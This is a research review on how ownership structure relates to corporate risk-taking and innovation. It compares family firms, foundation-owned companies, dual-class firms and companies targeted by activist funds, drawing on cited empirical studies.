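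In Duran and colleagues' results, the gap between family firms and others varied by country, depending on how well the law protects minority shareholders and how educated the workforce is. In some places the usual pattern in research spending disappears or reverses. For example, among listed Chinese companies not owned by the state, those with more family involvement reported higher research spending between 2006 and 2010.

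A more recent meta-analysis, *Non-family Managers and Innovation in Family Firms* (2025), examines whether hiring managers from outside the family helps family firms innovate, a question on which earlier studies had given inconsistent answers. Because it compares family firms only with one another, it can help explain why they differ but cannot confirm or overturn Duran and colleagues' comparison with other companies. That comparison is best treated as the leading estimate, still open to revision.

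### Founders and heirs

Much of the disagreement about family firms comes from grouping founders with heirs. Earlier studies generally counted companies that a founder controls without relatives as family firms, according to *Founder Controlled Firms and RD Investments New Evidence from Canada* (2019). Founder-controlled and heir-controlled firms differ from other companies in opposite directions.

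| Compared with other companies | Founder is chief executive | Family runs the company after the founder |
|---|---|---|
| Money put into innovation (Duran and colleagues) | More | Less, by a wider margin than in family firms generally |
| Innovation output (Duran and colleagues) | Lower | Higher, by a wider margin than in family firms generally |
| Patent citations, allowing for research spending (Block and colleagues) | More | Fewer |

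Duran and colleagues had not expected founders' output to be lower. Together with the citation results, the lower output suggests that founders spend heavily on fewer, more ambitious projects. Block and colleagues argue that founders tend to think like entrepreneurs, while many family managers are protecting the non-financial benefits the family gets from the company. They infer these motives from who runs the company rather than measuring them directly.

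The mix of founders and heirs in a sample can therefore determine its result. Suppose founders' companies spend 8 percent of sales on research, heirs' companies 3 percent, and other companies 5 percent. If founders run half the family firms in a sample, the family average is 5.5 percent and family firms look bold. If founders run a quarter, the average is 4.25 percent and family firms look cautious, even though each type of company spends the same share as before.

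Founders also tend to run younger companies than heirs do, and young companies often have new products to develop. A founder who gambled everything on research and lost would not be running a large listed company, so the founders in samples of such companies are mainly those whose gambles succeeded. Some of the gap between founders and heirs may therefore reflect company age and survival more than temperament.

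Founders' attachment to control also affects which risks they accept. Among the olive mills, founders were the owners least willing to join a cooperative, even though staying out roughly doubled the risk of failure. A founder may therefore take more technical risk than an heir and still refuse a safer arrangement that puts someone else in charge.

### Owners with most of their wealth in one company

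A family might also be cautious simply because it has so much to lose. Faccio and colleagues could separate this effect from family ownership because they knew how many other companies each large shareholder had invested in. Their main sample covered 46,691 European companies between 1999 and 2007, with about two thirds of the observations coming from Britain, France and Spain. The largest shareholder had 64 percent of the votes on average, so it could usually decide how much risk the company took.

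Faccio and colleagues found that profits varied more at companies whose controlling owners had more diversified portfolios. This was true whether they measured diversification by the number of the owner's holdings, the concentration of the owner's wealth, or how closely the company's industry moved with the rest of the portfolio. The gap in profit variability between the most and least diversified quarters of owners was 8 to 10 percent of the average.

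They then followed the same owners over time, which removes the influence of any lasting trait, such as a taste for gambling. The effect fell to between 3 and 5 percent. For the two more refined measures of diversification, an effect at least that large would turn up by chance about 7 or 8 percent of the time. So part of the original difference came from lasting traits of owners who diversify, and the remaining effect is modest.

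Acquisitions provided another test. If owners only bought companies that suited their taste for risk, buying a new one should not change how they ran the companies they already had. Across 2,185 acquisitions, the average buyer went from about 15 holdings to 22, and the profit swings of its other companies rose from 5.0 to 5.5 percentage points. This fits the theory that more diversified owners take more risk, although a period of confidence could lead an owner both to buy companies and to take more risk in existing ones.

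Having most of their wealth in one firm can make owners cautious, whether their horizon is long or short. For example, a founder with everything invested in one start-up may plan to sell in three years and be unable to afford a failure before then.

Earlier studies of large owners may have contradicted each other because owners differ in how widely they spread their wealth. According to Faccio and colleagues, some researchers assumed that a large shareholder has most of its wealth in the company, and others assumed the opposite. Anderson and Reeb found in 2003 that companies in which founding families held large stakes had higher operating risk, the reverse of what they would predict for owners with all their wealth in one company. In the European data, the size of an owner's stake correlated only weakly with the number of its holdings (−0.31), so it accounts for only about a tenth of the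 variation in how widely owners spread their money.

The European figures are weak on families because Faccio and colleagues could not combine relatives' holdings, so each person counts separately. If three sisters own three companies and vote as a block, the data show three owners with separate fortunes.

### Adopting earlier technology

There is much less evidence about how quickly family firms adopt technology that they buy, but the olive mills provide some. The traditional method pressed the oil from the olives, and the newer one used centrifuges. In Gomez-Mejia and colleagues' data, centrifuges appear in 2 percent of the yearly records from family mills and 20 percent of those from other mills. Family mills also had less than half as much machine power per worker.

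Much of this gap comes from timing. About 85 percent of the family records date from before General Franco's death in 1975, when hardly any mills had a centrifuge, compared with 48 percent of the others. Timing probably doesn't explain the whole gap. If no mill had used centrifuges before 1975, roughly 15 percent of the later family records would show one, compared with almost 40 percent of the later records from other firms. But the other firms include cooperatives, which at times received government money to buy equipment. A family that refused to join a cooperative also gave up the subsidy, and may have kept its presses because it could not afford to replace them.

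This delay differs from the one in the family innovator's dilemma, where a family hesitates because new technology would disrupt relationships it values. Here the family may have had nothing against centrifuges, but its insistence on control cut it off from the money to buy them. The difference matters for predicting what families will do, because a cheaper machine would remove the financial obstacle but not the reluctance to disrupt relationships.

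Evidence on digital technology is inconclusive, because Szewczyk and colleagues' results for American retailers depended on how they measured family influence. Neither they nor Gomez-Mejia and colleagues compared how thoroughly family firms and other firms tested a new technology before relying on it.

### Other explanations for the caution

If family firms are smaller than other firms, size could explain some of the differences between them. It cannot easily explain family firms' steadier profits, because small companies' profits vary more. In Faccio and colleagues' data, profits varied 18 percent less in the top quarter of companies by size than in the bottom quarter, more than twice the difference associated with the owner's diversification. A comparison that ignores size would therefore understate the caution of small family firms. Size is a more serious problem for comparisons of research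 spending, since a small company may have no laboratory.

Family firms might also be more common in older industries, such as food and retailing, where companies spend little on research, so a fair test compares companies within an industry. *Innovation and the Preservation of Socioemotional Wealth* (Gomez-Mejia, Makri and colleagues, 2010) predicted that family firms would spend less on research than other firms even within high-technology industries. This is a harder test of the theory, because every company in those industries depends on new products. If the prediction holds, the concentration of family firms in older industries cannot fully explain their lower research spending.

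Accounting differences are another possible explanation. Engineers in a family company may improve a machine between other jobs without anyone recording the cost as research. Suppose a family firm and a listed rival each spend 100 on development and each get 10 patents, but the family firm records only 70 as research. The family firm will seem to spend less and to produce about 14 patents per 100 spent, against the rival's 10. Unrecorded research could therefore account for two of Duran and colleagues' findings, that family firms spend less and get more output for what they spend. It wouldn't account for the third, that their total output is higher, unless family firms were really spending more than their rivals or using the money better. Nor would it explain why founders appear to spend more and produce less.

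Selection is the hardest explanation to rule out. Families often refuse to sell shares to outsiders because they would lose votes, and St. Gallen Business Review's *The innovation paradox in family firms* names this as one reason they have less money for innovation. But the refusal also determines which companies remain family firms. Suppose one of two identical family companies discovers a drug that will cost a billion dollars to develop. Its owners sell most of their shares to raise the money, and within a few years researchers count it as a widely held company with a large research budget. The other company has no such project, never needs outside money, and stays in the family. Comparing the two would show that family firms spend less on research, even if the second family would have spent just as much given the same opportunity.

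Pooling studies does not solve this problem. If most of the 108 studies in a meta-analysis compare companies that had already sorted themselves in this way, the average has the same bias, with a narrower margin of error.

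## Foundation-owned companies compared with other firms

A foundation normally cannot sell its company, so foundation-owned companies come closest to showing what happens when an owner cannot easily leave. Most of the research on them comes from Copenhagen Business School.

### How foundations keep control, and who watches them

The founder writes a charter and donates a controlling block of shares to the foundation, sometimes by will. Some founders do this because no heir can or wants to take over. Thomsen (2018) explains in *Foundation Ownership and Firm Performance* that the foundation lasts until it goes bankrupt or, in theory, until the regulator dissolves it. Most charters direct the foundation to preserve and develop the company and to spend the dividends on a cause such as research or art.

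Control rarely changes hands after that, because the foundation's board members would gain nothing personally from a sale and have a legal duty to follow the charter. Foundations that let outsiders buy shares often keep more than half the votes. Sweden's Wallenberg foundations, for instance, have over 50 percent of the votes in the investment company Investor AB but only 23 percent of the capital. One exception is Britain's Wellcome Trust, which gave up its drug company in a merger with Glaxo, arguing in part that this was best for the company.

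A foundation's board usually elects its own members. In Denmark, the government's Foundation Authority checks that foundations obey the law and their charters. It can demand information, appoint an outside auditor and replace the board, though it rarely does. Foundations also need its approval for extraordinary decisions that might endanger their purpose. But it cannot intervene in ordinary business decisions, which would normally include how thoroughly a company tests a new technology.

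Foundation ownership works differently from country to country. The German state of Baden-Württemberg exempts foundations from tax only if they stay out of managing their companies, so Bosch's foundation owns almost all of the company's equity but has no votes. In Italy, local politicians dominate the boards of many foundations that own banks, and those banks have more bad loans and less core capital than others. Since 1969, the United States has heavily taxed foundations that hold more than 20 percent of a company's voting stock, which is why nearly all the evidence on foundation-owned companies comes from Europe.

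Sometimes the same people sit on both the foundation's board and the company's. In *Managerial Distance and Virtual Ownership*, Hansmann and Thomsen report better economic performance where the two boards are more separate. They think a separate board sees the company much as a profit-seeking outside owner would. Listed foundation-owned companies have fewer independent directors than similar companies, but their directors serve for shorter periods, according to *The Governance of Foundation owned Firms* (2023). In *How Foundation Ownership Drives Sustainable Success*, Thomsen concedes that outside supervision is uneven and that board members with no share in the profits may have less reason to push for results.

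### What the Danish data show

Thomsen and colleagues identified 394 foundation-owned companies in 2003 and used their accounts up to 2012. They left out financial firms, companies with assets below 1 million kroner (about €130,000), and foundations whose work is mainly charitable or tied to government. They compared the remaining foundation-owned companies with all other limited companies above the same minimum size (about 50,000 companies a year), then with large companies only, and then with family firms. They also adjusted for size, profitability and industry.

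Their index of long-termism, which they adapted from a study of German family firms, ranks companies on nine items and turns the result into a score between 0 and 1. Three items concern investment: whether the company reports any research costs, how fast its assets grow, and how large its depreciation is. Three concern employees: changes in staff numbers, changes in pay, and job cuts. The other three concern financing: cash, other liquid assets, and the share of debt that is long-term.

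The table gives the difference between foundation-owned companies and each comparison group after these adjustments.

| Foundation-owned companies compared with | All other companies | Large companies | Family firms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variation in the largest owner's stake, percentage points | 3.5 lower | 2.7 lower | 2.6 lower |
| Odds of closing or being taken over | 36% lower | 58% lower | No clear difference |
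| Managers leaving per year | 0.07 fewer | 0.08 fewer | 0.03 fewer |
| Owners' capital as a share of assets, percentage points | 11 higher | 8 higher | 6 higher |
| Long-termism index | 0.012 higher | 0.007 higher | 0.010 higher |
| Financing part of the index | 0.040 higher | 0.045 higher | 0.040 higher |
| Employee part | No clear difference | No clear difference | No clear difference |
| Investment part | 0.016 higher | 0.028 lower | No clear difference |

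The largest and most consistent difference is that foundation-owned companies carry less debt. Before any adjustment, owners' capital financed 52 percent of their assets, compared with 42 percent at other companies. The gap in the overall index is only about a tenth of the typical spread between companies, and nearly all of it comes from financing.

Foundation-owned companies lose fewer managers only when compared with companies that have the same number of managers. Without that adjustment, they lost more each year than other companies, 0.13 on average against 0.07, because they had more managers. Thomsen and colleagues could not tell resignations from dismissals.

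Foundation-owned companies also last longer. Thomsen and colleagues estimate that 30 percent of them survive beyond the age of 40, compared with 10 percent of other companies. Part of that gap arises because a company is typically about 30 years old when its founder gives it to a foundation, so one that fails at 20 never joins the foundation group and is counted among the others. Comparing survival only from the age of 30 removes this problem, and the gap remains. By the age of 60, 30 percent of the foundation-owned companies have gone, compared with 80 percent of the others. But founders may have chosen to give away companies with better prospects than most others of that age.

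### Research spending

The Danish study records only whether a company reports any research costs, not how much it spends, and many unlisted companies publish no figure. On the investment part of the study's index, which includes this item, foundation-owned companies score higher than companies in general, lower than large companies, and about the same as family firms. Thomsen's 2018 review describes foundation-owned companies as more research-intensive than others and cites an earlier version of this study, but the published version cannot support that claim.

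Thomsen estimates that foundation-owned companies account for 5 percent of Danish employment and 50 percent of research and development, but these figures depend on very few companies. In *Foundation Ownership and Externalities*, a working paper, Kuhn, Poulsen and Thomsen (2015) found only 190 companies in the national accounts database that reported any research spending in 2011. Sixteen of them were foundation-owned, and these spent about 15 billion kroner, most of the total.

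The share also depends on the total used. Published accounts for 2010 show 21 billion kroner of private research in Denmark, whereas a government survey that asked companies directly found 37 billion. Fifteen billion is about 70 percent of the lower figure and 40 percent of the higher one. Either share is high for so few owners, but it mostly reflects foundations' ownership of a few large drug makers, including Novo Nordisk, and is weak evidence about a typical foundation-owned company.

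Schröder and Thomsen (2025), in *Foundation Ownership and Financial Performance*, compared spending by listed companies around the world between 2001 and 2020. They matched companies whose largest owner was a foundation with at least 20 percent of the votes to family- and investor-owned companies of similar size in the same industry. After adjustments, the foundation-owned companies spent more on buildings and equipment each year, by about 0.9 percent of assets. Including research spending widened the gap only to about 1.3 percent, and a gap that large would appear by chance about 7 percent of the time. So most of the extra investment went into physical assets, and any lead in research was small.

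The same paper compares listed foundation-owned companies with unlisted ones. The listed companies' yearly growth in fixed assets was lower by about 3 percent of total assets. Schröder and Thomsen suggest that outside shareholders press for short-term earnings even when a foundation has control. That would fit Stein's theory, although companies that list may differ from those that stay private in ways that size and industry do not capture.

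### Profits, growth and effects on other companies

In Schröder and Thomsen's sample, operating profit relative to assets was 2.4 to 2.8 percentage points higher at foundation-owned companies than at the others. Economists would predict worse results from owners with no personal stake in the profits. In Germany, however, Draheim and Franke found that foundation-owned companies earned a significantly lower return on owners' capital than similar companies, according to Thomsen's review. Part of the gap comes from low debt, which means profit is spread over more of the owners' capital. Another part comes from employing more people, a pattern that Draheim and Franke (2017) also report in *Foundation owned firms*.

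Investors in Germany have not seemed eager for more foundation control. In another study in Thomsen's review, Achleitner and colleagues examined 52 announcements of changes in foundations' stakes in listed companies. Share prices rose when foundations reduced their stakes but did not fall significantly when foundations increased them. In Denmark, foundation-owned companies' sales grew by 4.8 percent a year between 2000 and 2012, compared with 6.7 percent for other companies. The foundation-owned companies had steadier earnings.

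Kuhn and colleagues asked whether other companies benefit from having foundation-owned companies in their industry. In 2011, companies without a foundation owner were about 4 percent less productive in industries where the foundation-owned share of employment was ten percentage points higher. Among companies with at least 250 employees, the relationship was positive. Large companies may learn from foundation-owned companies' research, while small ones may lose customers to them. Alternatively, foundation-owned companies may be concentrated in industries where large firms were already productive. Kuhn and colleagues also found that productivity in foundation-owned companies did not help predict other companies' productivity a year later.

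Ratings of environmental and social conduct are more consistently favorable to these companies. *Foundation Ownership and Sustainability* (2025) reports higher scores for listed foundation-owned companies than for matched companies, and Thomsen puts the gap at about eight percentage points. The ratings cover general conduct, such as emissions, and provide little evidence of how a company tests a new system before relying on it.

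### Did foundations make these companies strong?

Founders rarely donate a failing company. Thomsen and colleagues point out that a company suits foundation ownership only if it has plenty of equity and can fund much of its own growth, because the foundation will not want new shares to dilute its control. Low debt may therefore be a precondition for foundation ownership rather than a result of it.

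In the most direct test of this, reported in Thomsen's review, Kuhn and Thomsen compared companies that switched to foundation ownership with similar companies that did not, and found no significant change in performance after the switch. This suggests that much of the strength of foundation-owned companies predates foundation ownership. The test covered only performance, so a foundation could still change a company's debt or its attitude to risk.

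Schröder and Thomsen reply that the foundations in their sample had held their stakes for 44 years on average, and that no founder can predict profits that far ahead. They also found that companies transferred more than 45 years ago had better results than those transferred recently. But the sample probably excludes companies that went bankrupt or left foundation control in the meantime, so the oldest cases are also the ones that lasted.

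Funding is another reason for caution. Nine industrial foundations, including the Novo Nordisk and Carlsberg foundations, helped pay for the Danish study. The original article omitted this, and Thomsen, Poulsen and colleagues (2019) disclosed it in *Corrigendum*. The grant agreement guaranteed the researchers' scientific freedom, and they have published unwelcome results, such as the lack of any improvement after a switch. Their summaries can still be more positive about foundation ownership than their tables support. In the Danish study's abstract, they report that foundation-owned companies score higher for long-termism in "finance, investment, and employment", although employment showed no clear difference from any comparison group.

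### Caution, or the means to take risks?

Suppose two companies each have assets of 100, with owners' capital of 52 in one and 42 in the other, as in the Danish averages. If a technology project fails and destroys 45, the first company has 7 of owners' capital left and the second is insolvent. Low debt therefore lets a company survive a larger loss, but it does not show that the company takes larger risks.

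Slower growth and steadier earnings suggest that many foundation-owned companies leave much of their capacity to take technology risks unused. Foundation-owned drug makers that spend heavily on uncertain research are using it. Long survival is consistent with both approaches, since a company can last by avoiding unproven technology or by having enough money to recover when it fails. A foundation's refusal to sell control also limits how quickly its company can raise money, which may slow the adoption of expensive technology even when the board is willing to adopt it.

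Foundations' patience also seems to weaken after losses. In the Danish data, foundation-owned companies lost about as many managers as other companies after a loss-making year, and more than family firms did. Their score on the long-termism index dropped below that of other companies. Secure ownership evidently did not give these managers the "quiet life" that Bertrand and Mullainathan found in protected American companies. A manager in a foundation-owned company might therefore have years to develop a system if the company can absorb its costs, but much less time if the project pushes the company into loss.

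## Dual-class firms from stock market listing to maturity

Unlike a foundation, a founder with high-vote shares can sell at any time. Dual-class firms therefore show how companies fare when the people in control are secure in their positions but have not committed to staying.

### The spread of dual-class listings

Adams and Ferreira compiled data on 3,290 American companies that listed between 2000 and 2025, excluding investment vehicles and companies with very cheap shares. The proportion with unequal voting rights rose from about 10 percent in 2000 to about 35 percent in 2025. It rose most steeply among technology companies (excluding biotechnology and drug companies) with venture capital backing.

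| Companies listing | Dual-class, 2000–2012 | Dual-class, 2013–2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Technology, with venture capital | 5.3% | 38.8% |
| Technology, without venture capital | 15.2% | 36.4% |
| Other industries, with venture capital | 3.0% | 12.6% |
| Other industries, without venture capital | 14.5% | 33.8% |
| All | 10.0% | 25.9% |

Dual-class firms are also larger than other firms when they list. They made up about 95 percent of the market value of newly listed technology companies from 2020 to 2022, and again in 2025.

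Founders account for part of the change. Among companies that listed from 2013 onwards, a founder was chief executive in 50 percent of dual-class firms and 38 percent of single-class firms. Among companies that listed earlier, the gap was under two percentage points. Even so, most founders who are chief executive at listing give every share one vote. Adams and Ferreira's data include 774 such founders at single-class firms and 219 at dual-class firms.

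Aggarwal and colleagues (2022), in a study that Adams and Ferreira review, attribute the trend to founders' bargaining power. After 2006, cloud computing let software companies start with much less capital, and these companies became more likely than others to list under a founder's control. A founder who needs less money, or can get it privately, can demand more votes from investors. Adams and Ferreira point out that such a founder could have asked for a higher share price instead. The founder may choose votes because a plan needs time, or simply because they like power.

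### How long chief executives stay

If extra votes protect founders' jobs, chief executives should stay longer at dual-class firms. Adams and Ferreira found that, among chief executives who had already left, those at dual-class firms had stayed an average of 3.95 years after listing, compared with 4.66 years at single-class firms. But dual-class listings are more recent, so that average leaves out many dual-class chief executives who are still in office. Among companies that listed by 2015, founders had lasted longer at dual-class firms, at 7.5 years compared with 6.0.

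A better method estimates the chance that a chief executive is still in office in each year after listing, which lets it count the years that current chief executives have already served. By this method, chief executives are in office for an average of 6.24 of the first ten years after listing at dual-class firms and 6.53 at single-class firms, a difference that could easily be due to chance. For founders, the figures are 7.25 and 7.12. The same method shows that founders stay 1.1 years longer than hired chief executives, so it can detect a difference of about a year. Only 21 founders in the data, including Meta's Mark Zuckerberg, were still chief executive 11 years after a dual-class listing. Adams and Ferreira suspect that a few extreme cases have shaped the popular view.

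Adams and Ferreira report that Aran, Broughman and Pollman (2025) studied why chief executives leave by matching 79 dual-class firms with twice as many single-class firms. The median chief executive lasted 5.6 years at the dual-class firms and 4.4 years at the single-class firms. Acquisitions explained the whole gap, since buyers had acquired 16 percent of the dual-class firms and 32 percent of the single-class firms. Replacements and resignations without an acquisition occurred at a rate of 7 to 8 percent a year in both groups.

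In this small sample, extra votes deterred takeovers but did not make boards more reluctant to replace a chief executive. In Chemmanur and Jiao's model, the threat of a rival's bid makes founders avoid projects that are slow to pay off, so the votes may give founders the protection they need to take on such projects. But a founder can hand over the chief executive job and keep the votes, so a chief executive's tenure can differ from how long the controlling owner stays.

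### Value and efficiency as companies age

The benefits of unequal votes seem to shrink as a company gets older. In *Sticking around Too Long?*, Kim and Michaely (2019) compared 920 American dual-class firms with similar single-class firms in the same industry and year between 1971 and 2015. In the first twelve years after listing, the dual-class firms' market value relative to assets was about 9 percent higher. The dual-class firms then lost about 10 percent more of their value than the single-class firms, which left the two groups roughly level. Their operating margins and labour productivity also worsened relative to single-class firms.

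Kim and Michaely argue that a founder's knowledge is most valuable early on, when outsiders cannot easily judge the company's plans, and that the founder later has more reason to use control for personal benefit. In companies where both classes of share trade, high-vote shares cost on average about 4 percent more than low-vote shares, and this premium was 3.8 percentage points higher in older companies. They infer that the private gains from control grow as companies age. Adams and Ferreira offer another explanation, that votes become more valuable as insiders' stakes shrink and the outcome of a vote becomes less certain.

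In Cremers and colleagues' matched pairs, only dual-class firms with relatively young founders in management accounted for the early valuation advantage, which became a discount from the seventh year.

Investors in 1930s Belgium seem to have made a similar distinction. In a study that Adams and Ferreira review, Moortgat and colleagues (2025) examined share prices around the time parliament abolished unequal shareholder voting rights in 1934. Prices rose for companies that had adopted unequal rights late, mostly after listing, but fell slightly for those that had them from the start.

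### What happened when companies changed their shares

Comparing companies of different ages cannot show whether unequal votes caused the decline. *The Dynamic Trade-Off of Dual-Class Shares* (Kim, Levit and Michaely, 2026), which replaces the 2019 study, examines 186 single-class firms that introduced unequal votes and 224 dual-class firms that merged their classes into one. It compares each group with companies that kept their share structure.

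When companies introduced unequal voting rights, their ratio of market value to assets rose by 0.21 in the first year relative to the comparison group. That is roughly a tenth of the average ratio for single-class firms, which is about 2.1. Most of the gain lasted five years, but it had essentially disappeared after ten.

The 2019 paper reported that innovation slowed as dual-class firms aged, but the 2026 paper found that citations to a company's patents kept rising after it introduced unequal votes. Eight to eleven years later, the companies were 12.7 percentage points more likely to have patents that others cited than the comparison group would suggest. Citations fell after companies merged their share classes.

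Better data may explain part of this reversal. Kim and colleagues found that a standard patent database leaves out many dual-class firms' patents because it drops any patent that matches more than one of a company's share listings. They filled the gap with Patent Office records. The new paper's main tests do not cover margins or labour productivity, so the 2019 findings on those still rest on the older comparison.

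Kim and colleagues argue that, without extra votes, shareholders could dismiss a founder who has spent years building something worth little outside the company. Extra votes remove that risk, so the founder works harder at the start. The founder's personal benefits from control then grow and reduce the gain. The rise in value was 0.34 in industries where equipment and staff are hard to move to other uses, and close to zero elsewhere. The rise in patent citations did not follow this pattern.

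Before the change, value and patents had moved in parallel at companies that later introduced unequal votes and those that did not. This makes it less likely that companies chose unequal votes because they were already improving. Selection is still possible, because a founder may know about a promising invention before it shows in patents or the share price. Kim and colleagues also compared companies across stock exchanges, since the New York Stock Exchange barred unequal votes until 1986 while its two main American rivals allowed them. Companies on the rival exchanges that introduced unequal votes gained about 0.28 in value relative to similar New York companies, but the comparison included only 22 companies with unequal votes.

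As companies age, their founders also seem to resist shrinking them. Among companies with very weak sales growth, Kim and colleagues found that capital spending in single-class firms was higher when investment prospects were better, but in dual-class firms more than twelve years old it hardly varied with prospects. Kim and Michaely found the same lack of response in hiring. This resembles the "quiet life" of managers protected by takeover laws.

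### Who innovates more with unequal votes

Dual-class firms do not spend more on research overall. In Kim and colleagues' data, they spent 2.4 percent of assets on it, compared with 4.2 percent for single-class firms. But many older dual-class firms were in industries that do little research, and spending is also a poor guide to results, so several researchers count patents instead.

*Dual-class share structure and innovation* (Baran, Forst and Via, 2023) matched dual-class firms with single-class firms that had similar takeover defences. Companies whose insiders had more votes relative to their shares produced more and better patents per dollar of research spending. The gains occurred mainly in companies short of finance and in highly competitive industries, and disappeared within ten years of listing. They also depended on having innovative people among the insiders, so giving extra votes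 to a founder with no talent for invention should not be expected to increase innovation.

The link with scarce finance fits Banerjee and Masulis's model, in which non-voting shares let owners raise money without losing control. Baran, Forst and Via described an earlier draft in *How Dual Class Share Structures Affect Innovation*, on the CLS Blue Sky Blog. They matched companies partly on patents pending at listing, so that dual-class firms would not look more inventive merely because they had more inventions on the way when they listed. The gains in that draft lasted only about five years.

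Baran and colleagues and Kim and colleagues thus disagree about whether the gains last. This may be because Baran and colleagues' single-class firms had other strong takeover defences, so their comparison shows only what extra votes add to those defences. Kim and colleagues' comparison group includes companies that shareholders could take over more easily.

In *Dual class shares and firm valuation*, Lel, Netter and colleagues (2025) used as a natural experiment rule changes that affected whether companies could have unequal voting rights. They concluded that bans reduced research output, value and profitability in the long run. Share price reactions suggested that investors favored unequal voting rights in research-intensive and well-governed companies.

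### Clauses that end the extra votes

A sunset clause is a term in a company's charter that converts high-vote shares into ordinary ones. It may take effect after a set number of years, when the founder dies, falls ill or leaves, or when the holder transfers the shares. Yelp, the review website, listed in 2012 with a clause that would end its unequal voting rights after seven years.

Kim and Michaely found sunset clauses in 66 percent of dual-class firms. Most of these clauses took effect only if insiders transferred their shares or let their combined stake fall below a threshold, which insiders can avoid. Only 6.4 percent of dual-class firms had a clause with a time limit. Founders rarely give up their votes without a time limit. Among 373 companies that listed with unequal votes between 1994 and 2015, only 15 percent had switched to a single class.

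Liang, Park and Zhang (2022), in *Riding off into the Sunset*, studied 2,061 companies between 1996 and 2019. Dual-class firms with sunset clauses had higher market values after listing than both single-class firms and dual-class firms without them. The relationship was strongest for clauses that depend on the founder's death, illness or departure. Dual-class firms had more patents than single-class firms, but the patents of those with sunset clauses tended to be of lower quality and explored less new ground.

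Liang and colleagues link this to executives' pay, which in companies with sunset clauses rose more with the share price but less with its volatility. That pay rewards steady improvement and gives executives less reason to take risks. Executives who may soon have to answer to ordinary shareholders might also prefer research that shows results quickly.

Founders and their lawyers choose whether to include a sunset clause, so Liang and colleagues looked for influences on that choice unrelated to the company's prospects. To predict whether a company would choose unequal votes, they used the founder's surname to estimate how far the founder's ancestral culture accepted hierarchy. To predict sunset clauses, they used whether a Silicon Valley law firm had advised on the listing. Both predictors are questionable, because a surname is weak evidence of how a person thinks and Silicon Valley law firms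 may attract more promising companies.

Kim and colleagues doubt that sunset clauses are as beneficial as they look. When dual-class firms without a clause merged their share classes, their value fell for some years, but the value of firms with a clause hardly changed. They infer that the clause had already weakened the founder's motivation, so merging the classes did little further harm. Another explanation is that investors expected the change and the share price already reflected it. In 2019, Kim and Michaely recommended time limits or regular votes by ordinary shareholders on whether to keep the unequal votes. In 2026, with Levit, they warn that such clauses may discourage the founders whose work creates the early gains.

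### Selling shares but keeping the votes

The clearest evidence on risk comes from established companies that introduced unequal votes. Bauguess, Slovin and Sushka (2012), in *Large shareholder diversification, corporate risk taking*, examined 142 American companies that did so between 1978 and 1998. According to Adams and Ferreira, the dominant shareholders, often founding families, already held 47 percent of the shares on average, so they had little need for more protection from takeover. Unequal votes let them sell shares without losing control. Over three years, insiders' ownership fell by five percentage points while their share of the votes rose by thirteen.

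In companies where insiders sold at least 2 percent of the equity, capital spending and profitability rose relative to the industry, and the companies sold businesses outside their main line. Their earnings became more volatile, but only enough to reach the industry norm. Bauguess and colleagues conclude that the insiders had been too cautious because so much of their wealth was in one company, and that selling shares made them less cautious. Faccio and colleagues found that in Europe, too, more diversified owners took more risk.

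The share sales may not have caused the extra risk, however. A family that plans to expand its company has good reason to rearrange the shares first, in which case the expansion would explain the volatility. It is also unclear whether the change was good for everyone, because selling shares corrects excessive caution but leaves the controlling owner with a smaller part of any loss. About half of these companies had new owners by 2004, the same proportion as among similar single-class firms, so unequal votes evidently did not prevent controlling families from selling their companies when they wanted to.

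### Why researchers still disagree

Adams and Ferreira called the evidence on unequal votes inconclusive in 2008, and still do. One reason is that dual-class companies have changed. Gompers and colleagues (2010) studied them between 1995 and 2002, when the best predictor of unequal votes was a person's name in the company's name, and the second best was being in a media industry. Results from family newspapers may not apply to a software company with a young founder. Smart and colleagues (2008) found that dual-class firms that listed in the 1990s were worth less relative to earnings than other firms, whereas Cremers and colleagues found that those that listed from 1980 to 2019 had an early valuation premium.

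Another reason is that researchers often combine votes and cash-flow rights in one measure. Masulis and colleagues (2009) divided insiders' share of the votes by their share of the cash flows. Where this ratio was higher, chief executives earned more, investors reacted worse to acquisitions, and the company's cash was worth less to ordinary shareholders. But suppose a founder has 60 percent of the votes and 40 percent of the shares, a ratio of 1.5. If the founder sells a quarter of those shares and keeps the votes, the ratio rises to 2. Any problems that follow could come from the founder's smaller financial stake, since the votes have not changed.

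In some of their tests, Gompers and colleagues entered insiders' share of the cash flows and their share of the votes separately. Only one result held up under every method: companies were worth more when insiders had a larger share of the cash flows. The link between extra votes and lower value mostly disappeared when they tried to account for how founders choose their share structure, though that correction has weaknesses.

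### Is a founder with control a long-term owner?

Many dual-class firms have no controlling founder. Field and Lowry (2022), whose work Adams and Ferreira review, found that only about a third of companies that listed with unequal votes between 1988 and 2017 were founder firms. In 22 percent, a parent company held the high-vote shares. Intel, for example, kept all the ten-vote shares and roughly 99 percent of the votes when it listed its driving-technology business Mobileye in 2022. Within five years of listing, 32 percent of the parent-controlled companies had new owners, compared with 15 percent of similar dual-class firms without a corporate parent.

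Founders usually keep control for longer, but insiders' financial stakes shrink. In Cremers and colleagues' data, insiders' average holding fell from 44 to 34 percent of the shares in the first eight years after listing, while the gap between their votes and their shares widened from 15 to 23 percentage points. New share issues may explain part of the fall. If sales explained all of it, insiders would be selling about 3 percent of their holding each year.

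In Stein's model, with the same invented values as before, a manager who sells at that rate, 3 percent a year, cancels hidden projects that would have returned up to 20 percent, although shareholders require only 10 percent. Even a founder whom nobody can remove therefore has some reason to cut staff training or trial runs of a new system before selling shares. That reason is much weaker than it is for a manager who sells a fifth of their shares each year, and it disappears in a year when the founder sells nothing.

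## Research and patents before and after an activist fund invests

An activist fund makes money by selling its stake for more than it paid, often within two or three years, so it has a strong reason to care about today's share price. A founder who keeps control and sells 3 percent of their shares a year has little reason to. If owners with short horizons make companies cut research, the cuts should appear at companies that activists target.

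### How a campaign runs

In the United States, an investor that buys more than 5 percent of a listed company's shares and intends to influence the company has to say so in a public filing, Schedule 13D. In the years most studies cover, it had ten days to file after passing 5 percent. An investor that only wants to own the shares can file a shorter form, Schedule 13G, but then isn't allowed to press managers to change strategy.

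Other funds may buy shares at the same time, a tactic that Coffee and Palia (2016), in *The Wolf at the Door*, call the "wolf pack". The funds make no formal agreement, so the law does not treat them as a single group, which would have to disclose its joint stake earlier. Each fund also keeps its stake small enough to avoid triggering a poison pill, a defence that dilutes any investor whose stake passes a set limit. Share prices tend to jump when the leading fund files its disclosure, so funds that bought beforehand gain immediately.

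The leading fund then pushes for changes such as selling a division, paying out cash or replacing the chief executive. Many companies settle, for example by giving the fund a seat on the board. If a company refuses, the fund can nominate its own directors and ask shareholders to vote for them in a proxy contest. A fund with 5 or 10 percent of the votes needs support from many other shareholders, including long-term ones, so the result does not depend on the activist's horizon alone.

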